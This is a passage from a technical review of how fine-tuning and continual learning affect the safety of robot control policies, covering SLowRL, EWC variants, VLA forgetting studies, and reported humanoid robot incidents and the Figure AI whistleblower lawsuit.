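Four runs are also too few to show that SLowRL never fails at trotting. If failures were independent and averaged 0.75 per run, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in four runs. The paper reports averages without any measure of spread, so a single bad run could account for many of the failures under full fine-tuning.

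### An hour of jumping on the real robot

The researchers fine-tuned the jumping policy on the real Go2 for 60 minutes, using motion capture to measure the position and speed of the robot's body. SLowRL raised the average reward from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning with the recovery policy leveled off near −15. The robot's foot contacts also became 9% more consistent with SLowRL.

In the test, a rank-1 correction improved a real robot's jump within an hour. The researchers report no count of falls or other failures on hardware, so the test doesn't show how safe the process was. Their summary mentions "near-zero safety violations", but the published counts behind that phrase appear to come from simulation.

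The headline 46.5% reduction in fine-tuning time also comes from simulation. It is the average of a 38% reduction for trotting and a 55% reduction for jumping. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute this to fewer restarts after falls, but that is unlikely to be the main reason. They also found that the robot learned at nearly the same pace with full fine-tuning whether or not it used the recovery policy, even though the policy prevented about half of the failures in trotting and three quarters of those in jumping.

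The SLowRL paper contrasts its method with that of Yang and colleagues, which it describes as needing about 115 minutes per task. That figure is the earlier study's total hardware time, and individual tasks took 28 to 45 minutes. In that study, the A1 robot did not fall in 45 minutes of learning an energy-saving gait or in 29 minutes of the catwalk, and it fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of balancing on two legs. These falls were counted on hardware, though the policies' task was easier than in SLowRL because they only chose settings such as step frequency and foot placement for a conventional controller.

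### Training with a frozen critic

SLowRL trains policies with PPO, whose critic estimates future reward rather than the risk of a violation. PPO needs these estimates to calculate each action's advantage. When Daneshmand and colleagues fine-tuned the policy with LoRA but kept the critic from the original simulator frozen, training failed to find a good gait. The critic's final error was 0.2, compared with 0.007 when they also adapted the critic with LoRA.

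An invented example shows how an outdated critic can mislead training. Suppose a robot is in a state worth 8 points of future reward, and an action makes it lean forward in mid-air. In the original simulator, the robot usually lands well from that position, so the critic values it at 10. On the real robot, many of these landings fail, and the true value is 4. The frozen critic scores the action as a gain of 2 when it is a loss of 4, so training makes a dangerous action more likely.

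In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), researchers also trained a new critic from scratch on a real humanoid, because some of the information available in simulation was missing on the real robot. They froze the policy network and adjusted only a small set of numbers that describe the robot's dynamics.

Low-rank updates may be enough for the critic, as they were in SLowRL. In *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), critics trained with LoRA from the start often led to the highest rewards. The proposed explanation is that low rank keeps a critic from fitting noise in its training data. Those tests measured reward, so they don't show whether the robots became safer.

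### Does low rank limit unsafe change?

Daneshmand and colleagues argue that low rank works as an "intrinsic safety filter" because a low-rank correction has too little freedom to fit noise or learn to switch abruptly between extreme commands, as full fine-tuning can.

The failure counts are consistent with this. SLowRL failed far less often than the stronger version of full fine-tuning, even though both had the recovery policy. But without a test of LoRA alone, it is unclear how much protection low rank provides by itself. LoRA might prevent most failures even without the recovery policy, or it might steady the robot only slightly, just enough for the recovery policy to catch it in time.

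SLowRL also made the robot's movements smoother. For trotting, the change in commands from one time step to the next fell by 88.9% between the start and end of fine-tuning with SLowRL, and by 38.9% with full fine-tuning. For jumping, it fell by 35.7% and 5.7%, respectively.

Full fine-tuning thus also made the commands smoother, but by less. Some of the difference could come from exploration noise, the random variation that PPO adds to actions to try new ones. SLowRL adjusts this noise during training, and less noise makes commands smoother even if the policy's average action stays the same.

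The learning rates also differed, at 0.01 for LoRA and 0.001 for full fine-tuning, because the researchers chose the rate at which each method learned fastest. They didn't report how often the robot failed at other rates. A lower rate might have made full fine-tuning safer, since the learning rate alone can determine whether a policy keeps its skills, as it did in FLaRe's experiments with a tenfold increase.

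At these learning rates, a low-rank update can be as large as a full one. Suppose both methods use the Adam optimizer, whose first step changes each trained weight by about the learning rate. In the layer with 65,536 weights, the first step of full fine-tuning then makes a change of size $0.001\times\sqrt{65{,}536}=0.256$, measured as the square root of the summed squares. With LoRA at rank 1, the first step changes $B$ by $0.01\times\sqrt{256}=0.16$. If the entries of $A$ are around 0.1 in size, $A$ has a length of $0.1\times\sqrt{256}=1.6$. With a scale of 1, the layer therefore changes by $0.16\times1.6=0.256$, the same as with full fine-tuning.

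The researchers also compared ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8. Rank 1 reached the original policy's performance first, after 75 minutes, and higher ranks had not overtaken it after 230 minutes. This is good evidence that one direction of change per layer was enough for the task. But the comparison measured only reward, and counting failures at each rank would have tested the safety claim more directly. Also, if $\alpha$ stays fixed, the scale $\alpha/\rho$ is eight times smaller at rank 8 than at rank 1, which could slow learning at higher ranks.

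Research on language models gives the claim some support. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) measured how far reinforcement learning moved a model's outputs from those of the original, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. This divergence increased with rank in all three model families. In one model, it was about one-tenth as large with rank-16 LoRA as with full fine-tuning. Each result comes from a single run of 300 training steps.

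Rottman and colleagues also derive an upper bound on this change for a simplified network with one layer. The bound grows with

$$C\,\big(2\sqrt{\rho}+\sqrt{d}+\sqrt{k}\big)^2,$$

where $C$ increases with the learning rate and the number of training steps. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, going from rank 1 to rank 8 raises the squared term from 1,156 to about 1,418, or by 23%. A tenfold increase in the learning rate makes $C$ at least ten times larger. The actual change can be far below the bound, and rank had a stronger effect in the experiments than this calculation suggests. Still, it shows that a low rank gives little assurance if the learning rate is high or training is long.

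Too high a rank can also make training collapse. In *Structure Over Scale*, another study of language models, raising the rank beyond a threshold made the policy fail suddenly, and it did not recover. However, in *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) cite concerns that LoRA fine-tuning can weaken a language model's learned safety behavior. Even a small change can be unsafe. If a robot's gripper passes 1 cm above a table, a correction that lowers it by 2 cm causes a collision.

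Low rank therefore probably helped SLowRL avoid failures, but the experiments don't show that it acts as a safety filter. A direct test would run LoRA and full fine-tuning without the recovery policy, at several learning rates, and compare failures at equal gains in reward.

### A safe region set by hand

The recovery policy helps only if it takes over at the right moment. Daneshmand and colleagues set the boundaries of the safe region by hand and call this a significant limitation. They found that learning the boundaries purely in simulation was often ineffective, because the learned boundaries did not match the contact forces and movements of the real robot.

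Yang and colleagues had seen a similar problem with Recovery RL's critic-based switching. Their critic, trained in simulation, was so cautious on the real A1 that the recovery policy controlled 75.6% of the steps at the start of catwalk training. With the hand-set limits, the recovery policy controlled 6.8%. The robot did not fall in either case. Yang and colleagues had adjusted the limits by running a random policy on the real robot and checking which ones prevented falls.

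They also found that a conventional controller worked better for recovery on the real robot than a neural network trained in simulation, possibly because the controller had fewer parameters to tune. SLowRL uses a neural network, so its recovery policy may face the same sim-to-real gap as the policy it protects. Unlike the method by Wendl and colleagues, SLowRL has no proof of safety during learning.

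A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. In *SafeExplorer*, a later study with the same first author, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots from scratch with a recovery policy available. For a two-legged walker, training with weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as training without one. The researchers recommend measuring a recovery policy's success rate before relying on it in training.

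*SafeExplorer* also points out that PPO assumes the policy in training chose every recorded action, which is wrong whenever the recovery policy was in control. The researchers therefore update the policy only on steps where it acted itself, while still counting the consequences of each recovery. They also train it to imitate the recovery policy, using only successful recoveries. A simulated Unitree Go1 fell an average of 830 times during training with this method, compared with 17,458 times with PPO and no recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues don't explain how SLowRL treats the steps controlled by its recovery policy.

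At the end of training, the simulated Go1 still depended on its recovery policy for about 5% of the steps, and it earned less reward when the researchers switched that policy off. SLowRL has no published test of this kind, so it is unclear whether its fine-tuned policies can stay within the safety limits on their own.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested SLowRL only on flat ground with moderate disturbances, and they expect that stairs or debris may require a higher rank. If low rank prevents some failures, raising it would reduce that protection on the terrain where the robot is most likely to fall.

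## Repeated adaptation and methods that keep weights near the original

A robot used for years will be adapted many times, and each adaptation can damage what earlier training achieved. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, put simulated robots through a series of changes and measured forgetting and safety. They compared eight learning methods, some of which penalize changes to important weights.

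### Robots that lose legs and change tasks

The main test uses HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with one front leg and one back leg. The robot earns reward for speed but incurs a cost of 1 for every step above 3.2096 m/s. The test has eight stages of a million steps each, in this order: intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact. The speed limit stays the same throughout.

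A four-legged "ant" goes through the same sequence with a limit of 2.6222 m/s, losing two legs at a time. In the last test, a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence, with two million steps for each task. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 for a mug lying on its side.

Coursey and colleagues made the problem easier in two ways. They signaled to the learning algorithm when each task changed, whereas a real motor may wear out gradually with no such signal. They also treated the constraints as soft, so violations count against the robot but don't end the episode.

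The study measures forgetting as the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, divided by the reward gained through learning. If a robot improves from 0 to 2,000 and starts its next visit at 1,600, its forgetting score is 0.2. The arm's score uses success rates instead of rewards. The study measures lost performance this way but has no equivalent score for lost safety. It reports safety separately, as the total cost during training.

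### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets a network learn a new task while penalizing changes to weights that mattered for an old one. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ the value of weight $i$ after the old task, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The importance $F_i$, an approximation of the Fisher information, measures how strongly the weight affected the probabilities of the policy's actions on the old task:

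$$F_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log\pi_{\theta^{\text{old}}}(a_n\mid s_n)\Big)^2 .$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and two weights have importances of 4 and 0.1. If training moves both by 0.5, the penalty is 5 for the first weight and 0.125 for the second. Training will therefore mostly change the second weight. Every completed task adds another set of penalties, so the network becomes harder to change.

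A weight's importance score doesn't show whether the weight matters for safety. Coursey and colleagues calculated these scores from the last episode of each task. For example, if a robot arm passed far from a mug in that episode, the weights that steer it around the mug could get low scores, and later training could change them almost freely.

The researchers tested two modified versions. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Ignoring a small deduction for effort, a cheetah running at 3.2 m/s receives a reward of 3.2 per step, while one running at 3.5 m/s receives $3.5-5=-1.5$. Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) keeps the reward unchanged and divides each recorded step's contribution to the importance by $c_n+1$, where $c_n$ is the cost of that step. A step above the speed limit counts half as much as a safe one, and a step with the mug on its side counts 1/91 as much, so the penalty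 mainly protects the weights that produce safe actions.

### Safety against retention

The table gives averages over five random seeds and all tasks. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID are constrained reinforcement learning methods. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID use Lagrange multipliers, as SafeVLA does, while CPO builds the cost limit into each policy update. Experience replay mixes recordings from earlier tasks into the new training data.

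| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
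| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

EWC alone did little for safety. It also didn't reduce forgetting on the cheetah, where it scored the same as plain PPO. CF-EWC's costs were close to plain EWC's. Protecting the weights that produce safe actions is not enough if the new task's reward still favors unsafe ones.

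The constrained methods cut the cheetah's cost by about 90%. Coursey and colleagues' claim that such methods tend to forget more fits CPO better than the others. CPPO-PID forgot no more than PPO on the cheetah, and PPO-Lag forgot almost nothing on the ant, with a score of 0.001.

Safe EWC had the lowest cost on the cheetah and less forgetting than every method except experience replay, which had hardly learned to run. It also had by far the lowest cost on the ant, 312 compared with 11,062 for plain EWC. But with the mug in the way, the arm completed only 14% of its tasks. A mug on its side reduces the reward by 450 per step, so the arm may have learned to move little.

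Low forgetting can also mean that the robot learned little in the first place. The arm trained with CPPO-PID has the best forgetting score in the table but a success rate of only 1%. Similarly, the cheetah's cost can be low because it barely runs and so stays under the speed limit.

Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally fail to combine safety with retention. The strongest support comes from the arm, where the methods with high success rates also had high costs and substantial forgetting. But the arm's costs varied so much that small differences between them mean little. PPO's cost, for example, had a standard deviation of 245,724, more than twice its average.

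In a side experiment, the researchers moved Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the training loss, and the results matched plain EWC's to every published digit. They suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms, but an exact match suggests that it had no effect at all. This would happen if the added penalty consisted only of recorded costs, which don't change with the weights and so contribute no gradient.

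### Violations when the task changes

In the running tests, violations increased at the start of new stages even though the speed limit had not changed. In the mug test, CPO's cost jumped when the arm switched from the faucet to the button. This first jump doesn't prove forgetting, because the arm had never learned to reach the button without hitting the mug. The cost jumped again when the button task returned, after CPO had trained on it for two million steps, which is better evidence of a lost constraint. Safe EWC had no such jumps, but that may be because its arm rarely completed a task and so rarely came near the mug.

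Penalizing weight changes can work better when training also limits the constraint cost. The survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes Safe Continual Domain Adaptation, which combines constrained reinforcement learning with a penalty on changes to important weights. In tests on a real robot, the method reduced forgetting and kept average constraint costs under control.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the weights. Before the policy learns a new task, the method calculates a region of weight values where the policy is provably safe on the old task, and training then keeps the weights inside that region. In two small grid worlds, this was the only method tested that kept the policy perfectly safe on the old task, while EWC could lose the safe behavior. The guarantee requires checking every safety-critical state, so it doesn't yet apply to a robot arm, whose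 joints can take infinitely many positions.

### Merging the old and new weights of a VLA

The cheetah's EWC policy had only 32 neurons per layer, so its results may not carry over to VLAs with billions of weights. For VLAs, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, propose a simpler method called RETAIN. They fine-tune the policy as usual and then average its weights with the original ones:

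$$\tilde\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}},$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ are the original weights, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ the fine-tuned ones, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1. If a policy had only two weights, with original values of (1, 4) and fine-tuned values of (4, 1), merging with $\alpha=0.5$ would give (2.5, 2.5).

Yadav and colleagues tested this on a real Franka arm with a version of π0. They trained it on 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard and 100 of putting plates into a dish rack. They collected all the demonstrations for each task in one setting and tested the policies with other objects, backgrounds and camera positions.

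Ordinary fine-tuning methods succeeded 70% to 80% of the time in the original setting, but only 30% to 50% of the time in new settings. The merged policies succeeded over 60% of the time with the plates and almost 80% of the time with the whiteboard. Most of them used equal shares of old and new weights. The researchers chose the share by testing candidates in one new setting, then kept it for the others.

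The merged policy also performed about as well as the original on older tasks. Yadav and colleagues describe this test as covering 44 tasks, but their list adds up to 44 trials of 17 instructions. Each instruction had only two to four trials, so a moderate loss on any one of them could easily go unnoticed.

Lowering the learning rate worked less well. In simulation, it slowed but did not stop the loss of old skills, and the policy performed worse on new versions of the task it was learning.

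For repeated adaptation, the researchers merged the policy after training it on the plate task, fine-tuned the merged policy on the whiteboard task, and merged again. On both tasks, the final policy outperformed one trained on the same sequence without merging. However, merging only shortens each step away from the original weights. With $\alpha=0.5$, ten rounds move the weights by half the sum of the ten fine-tuning changes, and nothing pulls them back toward their starting point.

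Merging can also create unsafe behavior that neither policy had. Suppose the two-weight policy lowers the gripper by the product of its weights, in centimeters. The original lowers it by $1\times4=4$ cm and the fine-tuned one by $4\times1=4$ cm, but the merged policy lowers it by $2.5\times2.5=6.25$ cm. If the table is 5 cm below, only the merged policy hits it. Earlier research found that weights between those of two models fine-tuned from the same starting point often give low error. Yadav and colleagues offer this as an explanation for their results, but a low average error doesn't rule out a collision in a particular state.

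### Reinforcement learning with little forgetting

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found that VLAs trained by reinforcement learning with LoRA may not need a special method to prevent forgetting. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on one simulated task after another, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The learning algorithm, GRPO, runs a group of attempts at the same task and makes the actions in the better attempts more likely.

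On one group of LIBERO tasks, the final policy succeeded in 81.2% of attempts, 24.3 percentage points more than before training. Performance on earlier tasks fell by only 0.3 points on average as the policy learned later ones, and the success rate on tasks outside the training sequence rose by 5.6 points. EWC and weight merging reached final success rates of only about 66%, because they restricted what the policy could learn. Forgetting also stayed low in a sequence of 30 tasks.

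Hu and colleagues attribute this to a combination of three things, and removing any one of them ruined the result:

- The policy learned from its own attempts. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen actions the policy already tries, so behavior changes gradually. Imitation can force the policy toward actions it would almost never have chosen. With imitation instead, earlier tasks lost 78.7 points.
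- LoRA kept the changes small. When the researchers trained all the weights, earlier tasks lost 40.9 points.
- The pretrained model was large. In a big network, the changes needed for a new task interfere less with old knowledge. A small network with 12 million weights lost 11.4 points, but its final success rate was only 13.1%, so it had little left to lose.

The experiments also suggest that the size of the weight changes, and how evenly they are spread across layers, matters more than their rank, whereas the SLowRL study claims that low rank itself prevents harmful changes. Raising the rank from 32 to 512 increased forgetting only from 0.3 to 0.6 points. The total change to the weights, measured by the nuclear norm, was about nine times larger with full fine-tuning than with either rank.

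The method may transfer less easily to policies such as π0, which generate continuous actions by gradual refinement. Hu and colleagues found that these policies often need tighter restrictions, such as a lower rank. They did not test on real robots.

### The dispute over how much VLAs forget

Two other papers from 2026 appear to contradict each other about forgetting. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, trained π0 and another VLA, GR00T N1.5, by imitation on sequences of simulated tasks. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, trained π0.5 on real robot arms and reported severe forgetting.

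Their results are much closer than the titles suggest. The table shows the average drop in performance on earlier tasks after the policy learned later ones, on a 100-point scale. A negative number means performance improved. The studies calculate the drop somewhat differently, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Study | Training | Drop on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Kim and colleagues (π0, simulation) | Imitation | 69.6 |
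| | Imitation with EWC | 60.8 |
| | Imitation with replay | −0.7 |
| Hu and colleagues (OpenVLA-OFT, simulation) | Imitation with LoRA | 78.7 |
| | Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 0.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues (π0.5, real arms) | Imitation | 81.0 |
| | Imitation with replay | −1.5 |

All three studies found severe forgetting when a VLA learned new tasks by imitation without seeing old data. *The CL triangle* (2026), a set of reading notes on these papers, likewise concludes that their data mostly agree. The resistance to forgetting that Liu, Kim and colleagues report depends on replaying old data, though VLAs needed much less of it than small networks trained from scratch. With 2% of the old data replayed, the VLAs lost about 10 to 20 points and the small networks 40 to 50. A few steps of further training could also restore skills that a VLA seemed to have lost.

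The real-robot experiments used two arms and ten tasks, including stacking bowls, hanging a cup on a rack and folding a T-shirt. In a sequence of five single-arm tasks, the policy scored about 99 on the first four immediately after learning each one. By the end of the sequence, its average on those four had fallen to 18, and it could no longer hang the cup at all. With replay, the average over all five tasks was 97.2.

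Keeping 2% of the old demonstrations was enough to prevent a drop on average if about one in five training batches came from them. The same schedule worked badly in a sequence that alternated between one-armed and two-armed tasks, because training on one arm suppressed the movements of the other. Zhu and colleagues therefore raised the share of old data to 30% and sampled two-armed recordings twice as often.

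They argue that simulated studies underestimate forgetting because the tasks resemble each other and may overlap with the pretraining data. They also object that these studies calculate the scale of the robot's actions from all tasks in advance, which is impossible when future tasks are unknown. These objections are plausible, but the three studies differ in too many ways to show how much each factor matters. For example, Zhu and colleagues trained all of π0.5's weights and did not test LoRA.

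Changing the scale of the actions could also affect safety. A VLA outputs numbers on a standard scale, and software converts them into physical movements using the range of actions in the demonstrations. Suppose an output of 1 means 10 cm/s after the first task. If engineers recalculate the scale for a faster second task, the same output might mean 20 cm/s, and the robot would perform its old motions at twice the speed. It could then exceed a speed limit it previously obeyed, even if its weights had not changed. Zhu and colleagues found that keeping the first task's scale gave the best performance, but they did not measure speed violations.

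### Retained skills and unmeasured constraints

None of these VLA studies reports collisions, contact forces or limit violations as a separate result. Hu and colleagues measure task success, as do Liu, Kim and colleagues. In their real-robot tests, Yadav and colleagues give partial credit for progress and deduct points for a few errors, such as flipping the eraser, but not for collisions.

Zhu and colleagues come closest. When the task is to put two cola cans into a box, they deduct half a point out of four for each can the robot knocks over, and another half point if it badly crushes the box. But they include these deductions in the overall score. With replay, the policy scored 97.5 on this task. If there were ten trials, that could mean the robot knocked over two cans and made no other mistakes, or that it knocked over nothing but failed to put one can in the box.

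Retained skill is therefore not evidence that a policy still respects its safety constraints. A policy could keep its success rate through ten adaptations while the robot passes closer to the table after each one. Fine-tuning on reward alone can even raise both skill and safety cost, as it did with FLaRe on fetching.

Tests that count safety violations show that success rates can miss many of them. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham (2026) examined six navigation policies in a simulator that allows sliding along obstacles. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of their successful episodes included a collision. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) gives examples from robot arms, including a successful run in which the contact force exceeded its limit for less than one control step, probably too briefly for a person watching to notice.

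Replay is also limited by what the old demonstrations contain. In *CarryOn* (2026), a π0.5 policy fine-tuned on 19,664 safe demonstrations still violated a constraint in 52.6% of simulated episodes. Replaying such demonstrations might preserve that level of safety, but it is unlikely to teach a constraint that the policy never learned from them.

Zhu and colleagues already test the policy on earlier tasks after it learns each new one, so their experiments would need only a small change to measure lost constraints. Reporting knocked-over and crushed objects separately in those trials would show whether violations increased as the policy learned more tasks or were present from the start.

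## Failures reported on real robots and the checks required after a policy changes

There is little public evidence about adapted policies on real robots. The best-documented failure comes from Luqia Technologies in Montreal, where two researchers tried to adapt OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action (VLA) model, to their own robot arm. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hochedel and Lalonde, 2026) reports that fine-tuning with LoRA produced perfect training scores, but the model no longer behaved as it had before.

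### OpenVLA on a UR5e arm

The arm was a UR5e, an industrial robot designed to work near people, with a two-finger gripper. OpenVLA ran on a remote server and produced about three actions per second using images from a fixed camera. Each action was a small change in the gripper's position and orientation, plus a command to open or close it.

Hochedel and Lalonde first tested the original model on recordings of another UR5 from the model's pretraining data. The predicted paths had roughly the right shape, but in the episode they analyzed, the motion along each axis was only 60% to 72% as large as in the recording. An error like this can cause a collision. At 72%, a gripper that should rise 20 cm to clear a box 15 cm high would rise only 14.4 cm.

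They attribute the shortfall to the way OpenVLA rounds each part of an action to one of 256 values. Rounding seems too small to explain it. If the values span 10 cm, they are about 0.4 mm apart, so rounding shifts each part by at most 0.2 mm.

On the real arm, the original model moved the gripper in a nearly constant direction and then almost stopped. Moving the objects on the table did not visibly change its path. The researchers then recorded 415 demonstrations of their own, in six datasets.

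| Dataset | Demonstrations | Recording method | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 100 | Script | Put an apple in a bowl |
| V1 | 95 | Script with added noise | Put an apple in a pot or bowl, lift cups |
| V2 | 30 | Script | Move fruit or a marker among distracting objects |
| V3 | 40 | Script with added noise | Put a screwdriver in a box, place several objects |
| V4 | 120 | Script with added noise | Move gears, with varied instructions |
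| V5 | 30 | Person guiding the arm by hand | Put an apple in a pot |

The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA on several of these datasets. Each time, the training loss quickly fell to zero and the accuracy reached 1.0, so the model reproduced the recorded actions perfectly. But when they tested the fine-tuned model on the recordings they had used to check the original, its outputs differed markedly on identical inputs. Training went about as well when they replaced the camera images with black ones.

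The paper reports no collision, excessive force or breach of a joint limit, and its detailed account of the real arm's behavior comes from the tests before fine-tuning. The case therefore documents lost behavior but not a lost safety constraint. The lost behavior is still dangerous, because a policy that barely responds to its camera can't steer around a box that someone has just put down.

Some of this weakness probably existed before fine-tuning, because the original model had already ignored the positions of objects on the real table. In another test, Hochedel and Lalonde added so much noise to the images that the target, a green cloth, was hard to see, but the predicted path stayed close to the recorded one. Brightening the noisy images changed the path more than hiding the cloth did. They don't state which version of the model they used, but the good match with the recording suggests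 it was the original.

### What went wrong in training

Hochedel and Lalonde conclude that the whole chain from data to motor commands matters more than the model's capacity. They list two kinds of possible causes of failure: mismatches in coordinate systems, timing, image processing and action scales, and demonstrations that rarely show how to recover from a mistake.

OpenVLA receives only an image and an instruction. If every image is black, the input is the same at the start of a task, when the gripper should move toward the apple, as at the end, when it should let go. No model can predict both actions correctly from the same input. If accuracy really was near 1.0 in the test with black images, then either processing had made nearly all the recorded actions identical, or the correct answers had leaked into the input. Either would be a fault in the training setup that more demonstrations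 would not fix.

The researchers also trained a much smaller network by behavior cloning on the same data, and it followed the recorded paths more steadily than either VLA they tested. They take this as evidence that the VLAs' design, and not just the data, is at fault. However, the small network also received the robot's joint angles and gripper position. It could follow a scripted motion from these numbers even if it learned little from the images, so the comparison doesn't establish that the VLAs' design is at fault.

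OpenVLA-OFT, the second VLA, trained more normally. Its individual predictions were smooth and plausible, but over a whole task the path drifted from the demonstration. Small errors add up when every action is a change from the current position. With a downward error of 1 mm per step, a gripper would be 6 cm too low after the 60 steps of a typical V0 episode, unless the policy corrected the drift.

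Training accuracy can't reveal such drift because it only measures how well the model predicts the next action from a recorded situation. Hochedel and Lalonde recommend testing whole motions in a simulator or on the robot during development, and checking whether the model's outputs change when the image does.

### Humanoids that lost control

The best-known public incidents involve humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree. In early May 2025, a video spread of the company's full-size H1 flailing while hanging from a crane near two men. Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, describes the robot knocking over equipment until one of the men regained control by adjusting its support. According to the AI-written summary in *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, the robot instead attacked an engineer and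 stopped only after a complete power shutdown.

New Atlas, a technology magazine, noted that someone had tethered the Unitree H1 to a stand by its head, which may have upset its balance control. Unitree had not yet confirmed an explanation. The magazine gives the robot's maximum joint torque as 360 newton-meters, which produces a force of 720 newtons at the end of a half-meter limb, about the weight of a 73 kg person.

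A second H1 thrashed in July 2025, again while hanging from a crane. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) reports that the crane collapsed and the robot narrowly missed nearby technicians. The robot belonged to a team developing remotely piloted fighting robots. VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* quotes the robot's handler, Cix Liv: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." Nobody has independently verified the video of the incident, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt.

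Liv's explanation is plausible. A policy trained to balance on the ground learns that pushing with a leg changes the body's tilt. In the air, the push has little effect on the tilt, so the policy may keep commanding strong corrections. If this is what happened, the policy was in a situation it had probably never learned to handle, and this could have happened without any change to its weights. Software that prevents the policy from starting until both feet register contact could have prevented the accident.

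In December 2025, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements in a test. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) collects news reports of the event. The robot may have copied the person's movement accurately while the engineer was standing too close.

More failures followed in August 2026, while teams in Beijing prepared for the World Humanoid Robot Games and the World Robot Conference. According to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), robots crashed into barriers and thrashed, and at least one broke at the waist. The summary attributes these failures to "technical failures", which could include anything from a loose cable to a bad policy.

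Fine-tuning is not a documented cause of any of these events. It may have contributed to some, but nobody has published the software history that would show whether it did.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a California federal court on November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says Figure fired him for warning executives about the robots' safety risks.

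Landymore summarizes the allegations in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*. In impact tests, the Figure 02 robot hit with twenty times the force that causes pain, which Gruendel estimated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. During a malfunction, a robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. The suit also accuses the chief engineer of removing a safety feature because of how it looked.

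Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would disprove the "falsehoods" in court. According to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), the law firm DDG's summary of the complaint, the company gave Gruendel a different reason in September, a "change in direction". The blogger Mike Kalil adds in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* that Gruendel had received a positive performance review five weeks earlier. These accounts make the company's later explanation look weaker, but they do not prove the safety claims.

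None of these accounts links the punch to fine-tuning or identifies the software the robot was running. The alleged forces still matter for adaptation. If the motors can fracture a skull and no lower-level controller limits their speed or force, only the policy prevents such a blow, and any update to the policy could remove that protection.

### Why accident records give no failure rate

No public source reports how many adapted and unadapted robots have had accidents and how many of each were in use, so we can't tell whether adaptation makes robots more dangerous. Suppose 12 adapted robots and 30 others had accidents. Adaptation would look dangerous if 100 adapted robots and 1,000 others were in use, because the accident rates would be 12% and 3%, but it would look safe if those totals were reversed, because the rates would be 1.2% and 30%.

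Official accident records are little help because they mostly concern robots that repeat a fixed program. A typical record describes the injury and the machine. Unless it also includes the policy version that was running and the date it was last changed, an investigator can't tell whether the policy lost a constraint in an update or never learned it.

News-based collections such as the OECD's have a different bias, because reporters cover a humanoid that thrashes on video but not an arm that starts scraping a table after an update. The labels also vary. The OECD monitor's automated explanations class one report of the G1's kick as an incident and another as only a hazard, because nobody was hurt.

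Some companies may not have the data either. According to DDG, Gruendel's complaint alleges that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents and tracking near misses. Near misses are much more common than injuries, so a change in their rate after an update would show up sooner.
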